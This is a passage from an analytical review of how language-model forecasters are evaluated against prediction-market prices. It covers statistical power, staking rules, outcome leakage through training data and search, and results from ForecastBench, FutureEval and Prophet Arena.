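If competition is making prices more accurate, any advantage a model still has is probably small, and distinguishing a small advantage from luck takes a great many bets. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a model correctly gives the event a 52% chance. Buying it earns 2 cents on average, but each bet wins or loses 50 cents, so the total after a few hundred bets depends mostly on luck.

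### How many bets a verdict needs

Researchers usually use a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. A model with no advantage then gives a significant result 5% of the time, and a model with the assumed advantage does so 80% of the time. The expected average profit must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 0.50/√n after n independent bets. For an expected profit of 0.02 per bet, solving 0.02 = 2.8 × 0.50/√n gives n = 4,900.

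Showing that the model's Brier score is better than the market's takes four times as many questions, or 19,600 by the same calculation. The model's score is better by 0.0196 when the event happens and worse by 0.0204 when it doesn't, so the average gap is 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Profit is easier to detect because it is a weaker claim, requiring a slope on disagreement, β, above 0 instead of above ½. This model's probabilities are correct, so its β is 1, which is twice as far from 0 as from ½. Halving the distance quadruples the number of bets. For prices near 0.50,

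n ≈ [1.4 / (d(β − t))]²

where d is the size of the model's disagreements with the price and t is the threshold that β must exceed. With a one-cent cost per contract, the threshold for profit is 0.01/d, or ½ for disagreements of 2 points. Detecting the profit then also takes about 19,600 bets, and betting loses its advantage over scoring.

| Disagreement, if the model is right | Bets to detect profit, no costs | Bets to detect profit, one-cent cost | Questions to detect the Brier gap |
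|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 | 19,600 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,200 | 3,100 |
| 10 points | 200 | 240 | 780 |

If the model says 52%, the market says 50% and the true chance is 51%, β is exactly ½. Detecting the profit would take about 19,600 bets without costs. The model and the market have the same expected Brier score, so comparing their scores would not reveal the model's useful information, however many questions were used.

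Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did a similar calculation for Foresight Arena, where agents forecast about seven Polymarket questions per round. Their Alpha Score, which measures an agent's advantage over the market, is the score gap. They assume that an agent disagrees with the price by 15 points and use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer questions than a two-sided test. Detecting a gap of 0.02 then takes 348 predictions, a gap of 0.01 takes 1,392, and a gap of 0.005 takes 5,567.

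They estimate that an agent could beat the price in a liquid market by about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. They infer this from published scores on other questions, such as 0.096 for expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, and haven't yet measured it on Polymarket. The upper end looks optimistic. The gap is 2β − 1 times the squared disagreement with the price, and a 15-point disagreement squared is 0.0225. To reach 0.03, an agent would have to disagree by more than 15 points or be right more often than its own probabilities imply.

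The leaderboard in their paper comes from a simulation, in which the names of Claude, GPT and other models label invented forecasters. The best of these beat the simulated market by 0.0049 after about 350 predictions, with a standard error of 0.0036. The simulation had given that forecaster a real advantage, but the test couldn't confirm it.

Under the same assumptions, a test based on profit needs less data. A gap of 0.01 with 15-point disagreements implies a β of 0.72. A one-sided test would detect the profit from such forecasts in about 130 bets before costs, while detecting the gap would take 1,392 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov don't weigh this advantage against their objections to profit.

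### Bankrolls and longshots

Full Kelly staking lacks this statistical advantage because its log growth equals the log-score gap, which makes the final bankroll about as noisy as a comparison of scores. In the 52% case, the Kelly stake is 4% of the bankroll. After 1,000 bets, the typical bankroll is 2.2 times its starting size, but the middle 95% of outcomes run from about a fifth of the starting amount to 26 times it. The bettor has a 27% chance of losing money, compared with about 10% when buying one contract each time. A single final bankroll is one draw from that wide range, so the average log growth per bet, reported with its standard error, is much more informative.

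Longshots are another source of noise. Suppose a model with no advantage spends $1 on each of 100 contracts that cost 2 cents and have a 2% chance of paying out. Each winner returns $50. The model has a 13% chance of picking no winners and losing everything, and a 14% chance of picking four or more and at least doubling its money. Staking rules that spend the same amount on every question, as Prophet Arena's does, allow these large swings. Buying one contract per question limits them because a 2-cent contract can then add at most 98 cents of profit. An auditor who uses equal dollar stakes should report the return by price range and the return without the largest winners.

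### When bets share an outcome

All of these figures assume independent bets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes two groups of Polymarket contracts, 12 on the United States and Venezuela and six on the United States and Iran, in which one event decided several contracts. If the results of any two of m bets have a correlation of ρ, the m bets count as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent bets. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12 Venezuela contracts would count as fewer than two independent bets.

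*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) averages each model's results within a market because the model's repeated forecasts covered overlapping weeks. That left 65 independent groups, enough to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. In even-money bets, an effect of that size would be an advantage of about 17 percentage points over the market price.

Comparing the model and the market on the same questions removes much of the noise, because a surprising result worsens both scores. In the Foresight Arena simulation, the best forecaster's Brier score and the market's each had a standard error of about 0.010. Treating them as separate samples would give their difference a standard error of 0.014, about four times the 0.0036 obtained by subtracting the scores question by question. The mix of questions also affects the scores. When Yang and colleagues reduced the share of sports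 questions in Prophet Arena, the market's Brier score improved from 0.188 to 0.149, a larger change than any advantage a model is likely to have.

A bootstrap can then put a range around the difference or the return. The auditor randomly draws as many events as the original sample contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. Drawing whole events, with all their contracts, keeps related bets together. The range still tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few events. For example, a thousand bets on one election night can't show how the model would do in another election. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that model evaluations in general have this problem when there are few groups.

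### The best of many attempts

An auditor who tests 20 forecasters with no advantage has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level, if their results are independent. Over 1,000 even-money bets, the best of the 20 would show an average return of about 6%, more than the 4% expected for a forecaster who correctly gives itself a 52% chance of winning each bet. Researchers have tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would look significantly better by chance.

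Testing five models with four prompts and three staking rules gives 60 combinations. Gu and colleagues found that different models did best with different staking rules. That is a good reason to try several rules, but doing so also makes it easier to pick one that did well by luck.

The top-ranked forecaster may also have taken a large hidden risk. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, where a system has to forecast American politics in 2025 from September 2024. An honest forecaster would average over both possible election winners. One that assumed a winner would have about an even chance of doing extremely well on dozens of questions, so the top of a leaderboard with many entrants is likely to contain forecasters who made such a bet and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate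 periods, with different forecast dates as well as different questions, so that the results don't all depend on one election.

Statistical corrections help if the auditor knows how many attempts there were. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* corrected for its eight main tests, after which several results were no longer significant. It is safer to choose the model, prompt and staking rule on one set of events and test them once on later events.

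### Outcomes the model already knows

More test data reduces the effect of luck but not of leaked outcomes. Testing on past events is quick because the results are already known, but those results may also be in the model's training data. A model betting on an old football season, for example, might have been trained on reports of who won each match.

Under some betting rules, a model can make a large profit from a faint memory of outcomes. Suppose a model's only information is a slight memory of what happened, so that at a price of 0.50 it says 55% for events that happened and 45% for those that didn't. Its Brier score is 0.2025 compared with the market's 0.25, which could be mistaken for skill. But buying one contract on the side the model favors wins every time. Even if only one question in 20 leaks and the other bets break even, the return is 5%, more than the 4% earned by a forecaster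 who correctly says 52%.

An extreme β can reveal such a leak. In the case where every question leaks, β is 10, so outcomes differ from the price by ten times as much as the model predicted. Ordinary forecasting skill is unlikely to explain that over many questions. But β may look normal when the leak affects only a few questions.

#### Training data

A common check for leaked outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check gives false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd's forecast. Training data is more informative about the period just after the cutoff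 than about later months, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of a leak directly by training two copies of an open-weight Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. The stories stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One story per question with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 16 stories improved it by about 0.04. One leaked article per question could therefore account for the low end of the advantage that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect from a skilled agent. With 64 stories, the score improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth, whose surprising outcomes also pay a bettor the most.

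Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared four leading models with models that had later cutoffs. But their tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11 Brier points, so they couldn't rule out leaks as large as a realistic advantage. They found a jump of 0.078 Brier points at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared its scores with those of forecasts that related models had made in real time. This is fairly strong evidence of leakage, although the comparison has only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with other models gave a smaller, non-significant jump.

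Published cutoffs are only approximate as well. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The model could have guessed the date from earlier reports. The release date is a safer boundary, because a model can't have learned about later events unless someone updates it or gives it new information.

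#### Search results

A model that searches the web can find the answer even if its training data doesn't contain it. Many tests try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected about 100 pages for each of about 390 resolved questions and used a language model to check the pages for information from after the cutoff date.

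| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave a major clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

For a question about North Korean missile tests with a 2021 cutoff, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar link to news of a December 2023 launch. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

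El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong clues. They had chosen questions whose answers appeared in the search results, so the average effect in a full test would be smaller.

Search rankings can leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently. The pages may be old, but their ranking reflects which ones later became important.

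#### Questions and prices

The choice of questions for a test can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a test in 2025 includes this as a resolved question, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that early resolution gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another.

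Prices need accurate timestamps as well. Suppose a contract trades at 0.40 in the morning, news breaks at noon and the price rises to 0.70. A model that reads the news and forecasts 68% in the evening appears very skilled when compared with the morning price, but its forecast adds nothing to the evening price. If the model's input includes the price, a price recorded after the event practically reveals the outcome.

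### Live tests and replays

Better replays search a frozen archive instead of the current web. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Its search tool checks each item's creation time against the forecast date and, as a second safeguard, skips the months after that date. All nine open-weight models in the test came out before the test period. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them, and the best went from 0.234 to 0.179. But it worsened forecasts of whether a song would top the Billboard chart, because the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that it would.

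These safeguards work well against leaks through search, but the way the markets were selected reintroduces the outcomes. Ye, Dineen and colleagues kept only markets where the archive strongly supported the side that won, which removes cases where the discussion was misleading and probably exaggerates the benefit of searching. They also balanced the results, ending with 106 markets that resolved Yes and 110 that resolved No, although 83% of the original pool had resolved No. Balancing would make a betting test invalid. Suppose 100 contracts cost 17 cents each and 17 of them pay out $1. If the test keeps those 17 and only 17 of the losers, a program that buys every remaining contract will nearly triple its money. The published results don't compare the models with the market price, so this distortion doesn't affect them, but they also don't show that the models have an advantage over the market.

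Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, replayed Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. They reserved 1,338 earlier events for training and tested 12 models on 230 later ones. Every model did worse than the market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market (lower is better). These scores add the errors for all possible outcomes, so they are higher than scores for yes/no questions. The researchers also used outcomes to select events. They dropped events where the market was nearly certain and right, but could keep those where it was nearly certain and wrong. This makes the market look worse than it was, so the models' failure to beat it is more convincing. In general, leaked outcomes make models look better, so losing to the market in a replay is stronger evidence than beating it.

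Claims that models match the best human forecasters have mostly come from replays of past questions. One claim from 2024 rested on 177 questions, on which the model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. That difference of 0.0018 is less than a tenth of the smallest difference that about 350 questions can detect, by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculation. In live tests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters outscored teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. These results were also noisy. In the second comparison, the bots trailed by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead.

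The main drawback of live tests is how long they take. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think Foresight Arena could complete 200 rounds in a year, or about 1,400 questions. At that rate, it would take three and a half years to detect the profit from a correct 2-point disagreement with the market, assuming no costs, and 14 years to detect the Brier gap. The model would be obsolete by then. A live test can cover more markets at once, but many of them will depend on the same news.

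It makes sense to use replays to choose a model, prompt and staking rule, then fix all three and run a live test large enough to detect the advantage seen in the replay. Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend live trading for profit as the final test of a forecasting system. A live test also produces forecasts that leaked outcomes can't have influenced. Researchers can compare later replays with these forecasts, as Zhang and Stadie did with GPT-5.5.

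## Forecasting tournaments scored by accuracy

Forecasting tournaments are the largest live tests of language models' probabilities. They score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, and nobody places a bet. By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as elite human forecasters in two of them, ForecastBench and FutureEval. But many of these systems saw market prices or could look them up, so a good score doesn't show how much information they added beyond the price.

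### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench in rounds of 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data series such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and entrants receive the market's price for each from ten days before their forecasts are due. Manifold's prices come from trading with play money, and Metaculus's "price" is a combination of its members' forecasts, with no trading.

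Entrants answer different questions in different rounds, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, it measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Subtracting that error from the forecaster's squared error gives the score gap with its sign reversed.

The institute then puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced this scale in March 2026 as the Brier Index:

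Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and a Brier score of 0.09 gives 70. Kučinskas and colleagues said that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question it equals 100 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and published an addendum explaining why the ranking of forecasters doesn't change.

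A forecaster's index can also change without any new forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. They had made all their forecasts in July 2024, and their score gap was +0.0173 throughout. The index fell because it includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen by 37%. Indexes are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date.

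### The parity claim and its critics

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In March 2026 they led ForecastBench with an overall index of 70.6, compared with 67.9 for the best AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line projected that AI would catch up in May 2027. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them.

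The top system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, and has several models forecast before another model reviews their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The corresponding figures for two entries from xAI and one from Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment, since dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

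These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because a noisy comparison can easily miss a real difference. The institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had questioned the benchmark in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The company pointed out that four Google DeepMind models had passed the superforecasters on an early leaderboard in March, but only one was still ahead in mid-April, after more questions had resolved. That leaderboard contains only dataset questions, and by July it had 17 entries above the superforecasters. The company also objected that AI developers now know the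 sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responded to the parity claim by arguing that the human baseline was a snapshot of people working largely alone with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also argued that some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that the new round would only "reset the clock" on the problem if it repeated the old design.

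The objection about teamwork seems right if the claim is that AI has matched the best that superforecasters can do. It is less clear that the age of the baseline favors AI. The benchmark compares how far superforecasters beat market prices in 2024 with how far an AI system beats them in 2026. If prices have become harder to beat since 2024, the comparison understates the AI system's accuracy.

The mix of questions could matter too, because forecasters do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%. Dominus checked this for the superforecasters by reweighting their questions to match the prices in the full pool. Their score gap rose only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

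### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares bots with human forecasters in its FutureEval tournaments. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten members of the bot team by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

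The head-to-head score for a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 66%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66) = −9.5. If the Pros' probabilities had been market prices, the score divided by 100 would be the growth in log wealth of a full Kelly bettor who used the bots' probabilities.

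| Round | Bots' average score against Pros | Typical Kelly result per question |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −10.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −8.5% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −16.2% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −18.2% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −0.3% |

The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Pros' tiny lead in summer (two-sided p = 0.935) is no evidence that they were better, but it doesn't show that the teams were equal either. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is compatible with either side being about six points better. The change between spring and summer could also easily be noise (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is much too large to dismiss as noise.

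Four of the ten human Pros beat every bot in the summer round, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an entry from Preseen, an AI company he works with, finished third in spring 2026. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches because the Cup isn't a controlled comparison between people and machines. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

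FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts, which prevents bots from copying them, but bots can still read prices on Polymarket. If market prices are about as accurate as the Pros' forecasts on some of these questions, a bot could match the Pros' accuracy on those questions by repeating the price. It would get the same head-to-head score as a bot that reached the same number through its own research.

### A forecaster that copies the price

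The institute publishes ForecastBench's forecasts and prices, so it is possible to measure how well an entrant would score by copying the market price. Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions to calculate the index of an imaginary entrant that submits the price it was shown. On August 11, 2026, that index was 70.93. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher and Cassi's entry from May scored 5.67 points higher, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than the imaginary entrant.

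An entrant that looked up the price on the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.26. On 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the newer prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older prices 0.0843. Ten days of news therefore improved the market's score by 0.0076, about a third of Cassi's advantage over the newer price.

Dominus then used a bootstrap to test the average score gap of each of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. To account for the number of tests, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limited the expected share of false findings to 5%.

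After the correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the newer price, although Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given. A forecaster that copied the older price exactly would have an expected gap of −0.0076, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price in their prompt. The newer price is a fair standard for systems that can search the web but harsh for those that can't.

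Two forecasters came close to beating the market.

| Forecaster | Score gap | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's entry of May 2026 | +0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | +0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these uncorrected p-values deserve attention because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but less so for Cassi. The institute had singled out Cassi's entry because it ranked first on market questions, and the later test included many of the same results. New questions would better test whether Cassi's advantage is real.

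The absence of a proven winner is weaker evidence than the large number of losers, because the test could easily have missed a real advantage of plausible size. To pass the correction on its own, an entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001. With as much noise as in Cassi's results, that would require a score gap of roughly 0.033, which is above the 0.03 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave as the upper end for a skilled agent.

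Many entries closely resemble the market. Of the 531 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. In an earlier check by the institute, quoted by Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and they matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time. A close match doesn't prove copying, since a forecaster may reach the same number independently, especially when the outcome is almost certain, and half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%.

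The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Starting from the price made sense for both human forecasters and AI systems if the aim was to give the best probability. It is a problem only when readers treat the resulting score as evidence of independent judgment.

### Forecasts with and without the price

ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. These models are simpler than the leading systems, but comparing the two runs shows how much of a score can come from the price. The table also includes their median results on market questions.

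| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's entry of May 2026 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |

Within matched pairs, showing the models the market price raised the index by a median of 15.7 points, and the index rose in 29 of 30 runs. But the models would have done better by repeating the price than by adjusting it. When they weren't shown the price, they did barely better than if they had answered 50% every time.

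The question-only test by Li and colleagues, which used 3,000 Polymarket questions, gave slightly better results. The four Claude models' scores correspond to indexes of about 56 to 57. A small Qwen model had an index of 52, which was significantly worse than the constant forecast. These figures are only roughly comparable with ForecastBench's, because the questions differ and Li and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty.

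Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009 on the same questions. A single model's scores varied much more between subjects. Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sports and 0.102 on geopolitics, although the geopolitics score covers only 34 questions. On questions that resolved after the training cutoffs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.42 on earlier questions. Averaging models' forecasts helps less when they tend to be wrong about the same events.

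A model that never sees a price can't copy it, so its improvement over the constant forecast must come from other information. But the price may well already reflect that information. For example, a model might give a small party a low probability of winning an election and be right, when the price was already 2 cents. Finding out whether a model adds information requires comparing its forecasts with prices, even if the model never sees them. Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results can't show whether the models had any information that traders lacked.

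### Adding a forecast to the price

The 442 forecasters with a worse score than the market might still have useful information, if their slope on disagreement, β, is between 0 and ½. To detect it, researchers first predict the outcomes from the price alone, then add the model's forecast and measure how much the prediction improves:

logit Pr(Yes) = a + b · logit(q)

logit Pr(Yes) = a + b · logit(q) + c · logit(p)

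Fitting both equations to the same questions also corrects the price for systematic errors, such as being too close to 50%. A program that only exploited those errors would add nothing in the second equation. The increase in the average log score, in units called nats, measures the added information. A gain of 0.01 nats means the combined forecast typically gives about 1% more probability to what happened, for example 60.6% instead of 60%. Such tests come from economics, where Fair and Shiller used one in 1989 to compare forecasts.

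*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) applied the test to 370,972 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench. The forecasts came from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026 and covered models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series. The preprint names no individual authors, and Vaticinus Research develops its own forecasting systems.

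Adding a variable to an equation slightly improves its fit to the data, even if the variable is random. With N questions, the expected improvement from a useless forecast is about 1/(2N), which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount from every result. This reduced the models' average gain by about three quarters, from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats, and that of 23 superforecasters by about a sixth, from 0.109 to 0.091.

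If the market had already corrected the systematic errors in its prices, a Kelly bettor who combined the price with an average model's forecast would gain about 0.1% per bet before costs. With an average superforecaster's forecast, the gain would be 9.5%. One cent of trading costs would probably erase the gain from the model's forecast but not the gain from the superforecaster's.

The estimates don't improve with newer models. The average gain fell by 0.004 nats a year, with a 95% interval from 0.0017 to 0.0078. Part of the decline might reflect changes in the questions, since the number of resolved questions dropped from about 250 per round to between 40 and 100 in 2026. But Vaticinus Research found no sign of an upward trend in any version of the analysis.

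Showing models the price didn't change their added information much either. In the 2024 round, seeing the price improved Brier scores in all 17 groups of related models, but their gain in the combined equation stayed close to zero. Before the correction for random improvement, it was 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. The models had little information beyond the price to begin with, so copying the price could not reduce it much.

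The comparison with superforecasters is much less certain. It rests on one round, in which the average person answered only about 28 market questions. The correction for random improvement assumes a large sample, and there were too few answers to check the human result by fitting the equation on some questions and testing it on others. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters' advantage over the models was 0.087 nats, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.177. Vaticinus Research treats the human result as proof that the test can find added information, which is a better use of the result than the headline ratio of 75 to 1.

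Timing may explain some of the human advantage. Vaticinus Research reports a market Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus reports 0.1003 on almost the same set. The scores probably differ because Vaticinus Research used the older prices from the prompts. If so, some of what the superforecasters added could have come from ten days of news that many of the models did not have.

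The result for models also applies mainly to single models with standard prompts. Systems from outside teams, which often search the web and combine several models, added 0.0040 nats on average, compared with 0.0012 for ForecastBench's own models (p = 0.04), but the difference depends on one good round. It is consistent with the result of Alur and colleagues, who combined forecasts from a system that searched for news with real market prices and got better forecasts than the prices alone. Research may help a model find information that isn't in the price yet, but the ForecastBench data are too limited to show that it does.

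This test can't rank individual models, at least with a single round of questions. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half and compared the models' rankings between the halves. Rankings by Brier score had an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for rankings by the weight c on the model's forecast and 0.09 for rankings by the gain in nats. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular model adds information would need several rounds or much larger disagreements between the model's forecasts and the price.

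When all models answer the same questions, subtracting the market's Brier score from each model's score leaves their ranking unchanged, but it shows whether each model beat the market. In the July 2024 round, the market scored 0.069 and all 130 model setups did worse. The best, GPT-4o at 0.100, had the market price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15. GPT-4o's estimated gain beyond the price was −0.0005 nats.

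### What accuracy scores and betting returns each add

Accuracy scores can test probabilities for events that no one trades. Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, and many AI systems now appear to do better on them than superforecasters did. A betting test would have to leave these questions out unless someone created a market for them. For a company that wants to forecast its own sales, good scores on similar data series are more relevant than profits from betting on football matches.

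A good Brier score is also better evidence than betting profit that people can use a model's probabilities without adjusting them. Exaggerated forecasts, like the 90% in the rate-cut case, can still make money, but the Brier score penalizes them.

Betting returns are more informative than accuracy scores when the model has already seen a good forecast. An entrant that copied the market price in its prompt would rank above most of ForecastBench's leaderboard, but it would never find a bet worth making at that price. Bets could also help separate the 442 forecasters that scored worse than the market into those that had some information and those that only added noise to the price.

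For the few forecasters with a positive score gap, the identity for proportional bets gives a minimum profit. On the questions in Dominus's analysis, such bets would have made at least 0.022 per question with Cassi's forecasts and 0.0173 with the superforecasters', before costs. Many of those bets could not have been made with real money, since they would have been on Metaculus forecasts or in play-money markets. The calculation also assumes that the bettor could trade at the price on the due date.

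If an auditor uses market prices from the wrong date, a system that only copies the market could look like a skilled bettor. If the system submitted the latest price but the auditor settled its bets at the price from ten days earlier, proportional bets would show a profit of at least 0.0076 per question on the 3,175 questions with both prices.

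## Simulated bets placed on models' recorded forecasts

An auditor who has saved a model's forecasts and the market prices at the time can calculate what any betting rule would have earned. Because the model supplies only probabilities, the auditor can apply several rules to the same forecasts to see how much of the return depends on the rule. Published simulations seem to contradict each other. In 2025 every model on one leaderboard lost money, but in 2026 some models made simulated returns above 25%.

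### Prophet Arena's one-dollar bets

Prophet Arena gives every model the same news sources and Kalshi prices, then asks for a probability for each contract. Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 models and model settings on 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 contracts, about 53 per event.

The simulated bettor spends $1 on each market. It divides the model's probability of Yes by the price of Yes, does the same for No, and puts the whole dollar on the side with the higher ratio. Suppose Yes costs $0.40, No costs $0.62 and the model's probability of Yes is 45%. The ratios are 1.125 for Yes and 0.887 for No, so the bettor buys 2.5 Yes contracts, which pay $2.50 if the event happens. The model's return is the average payout per dollar, so 1 means breaking even.

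| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Payout per dollar (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 (0.901 to 0.985) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 (0.812 to 0.916) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 (0.808 to 1.010) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 (0.830 to 0.936) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 (0.765 to 0.845) |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 (0.856 to 0.942) |

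GPT-5 ranked first of these five models on both Brier score and return, but the two rankings differ below it. Grok 4 had the second-best Brier score but the fourth-best return. That difference could easily be noise, since Grok 4's interval for the return lies entirely inside Claude Sonnet 4's.

The two measures also weight questions differently. The Brier score is first averaged across the contracts within each event, so every event counts equally, whereas the return comes from betting one dollar on every contract. An election with 50 candidates therefore counts 50 times in the return, and most of its contracts are longshots.

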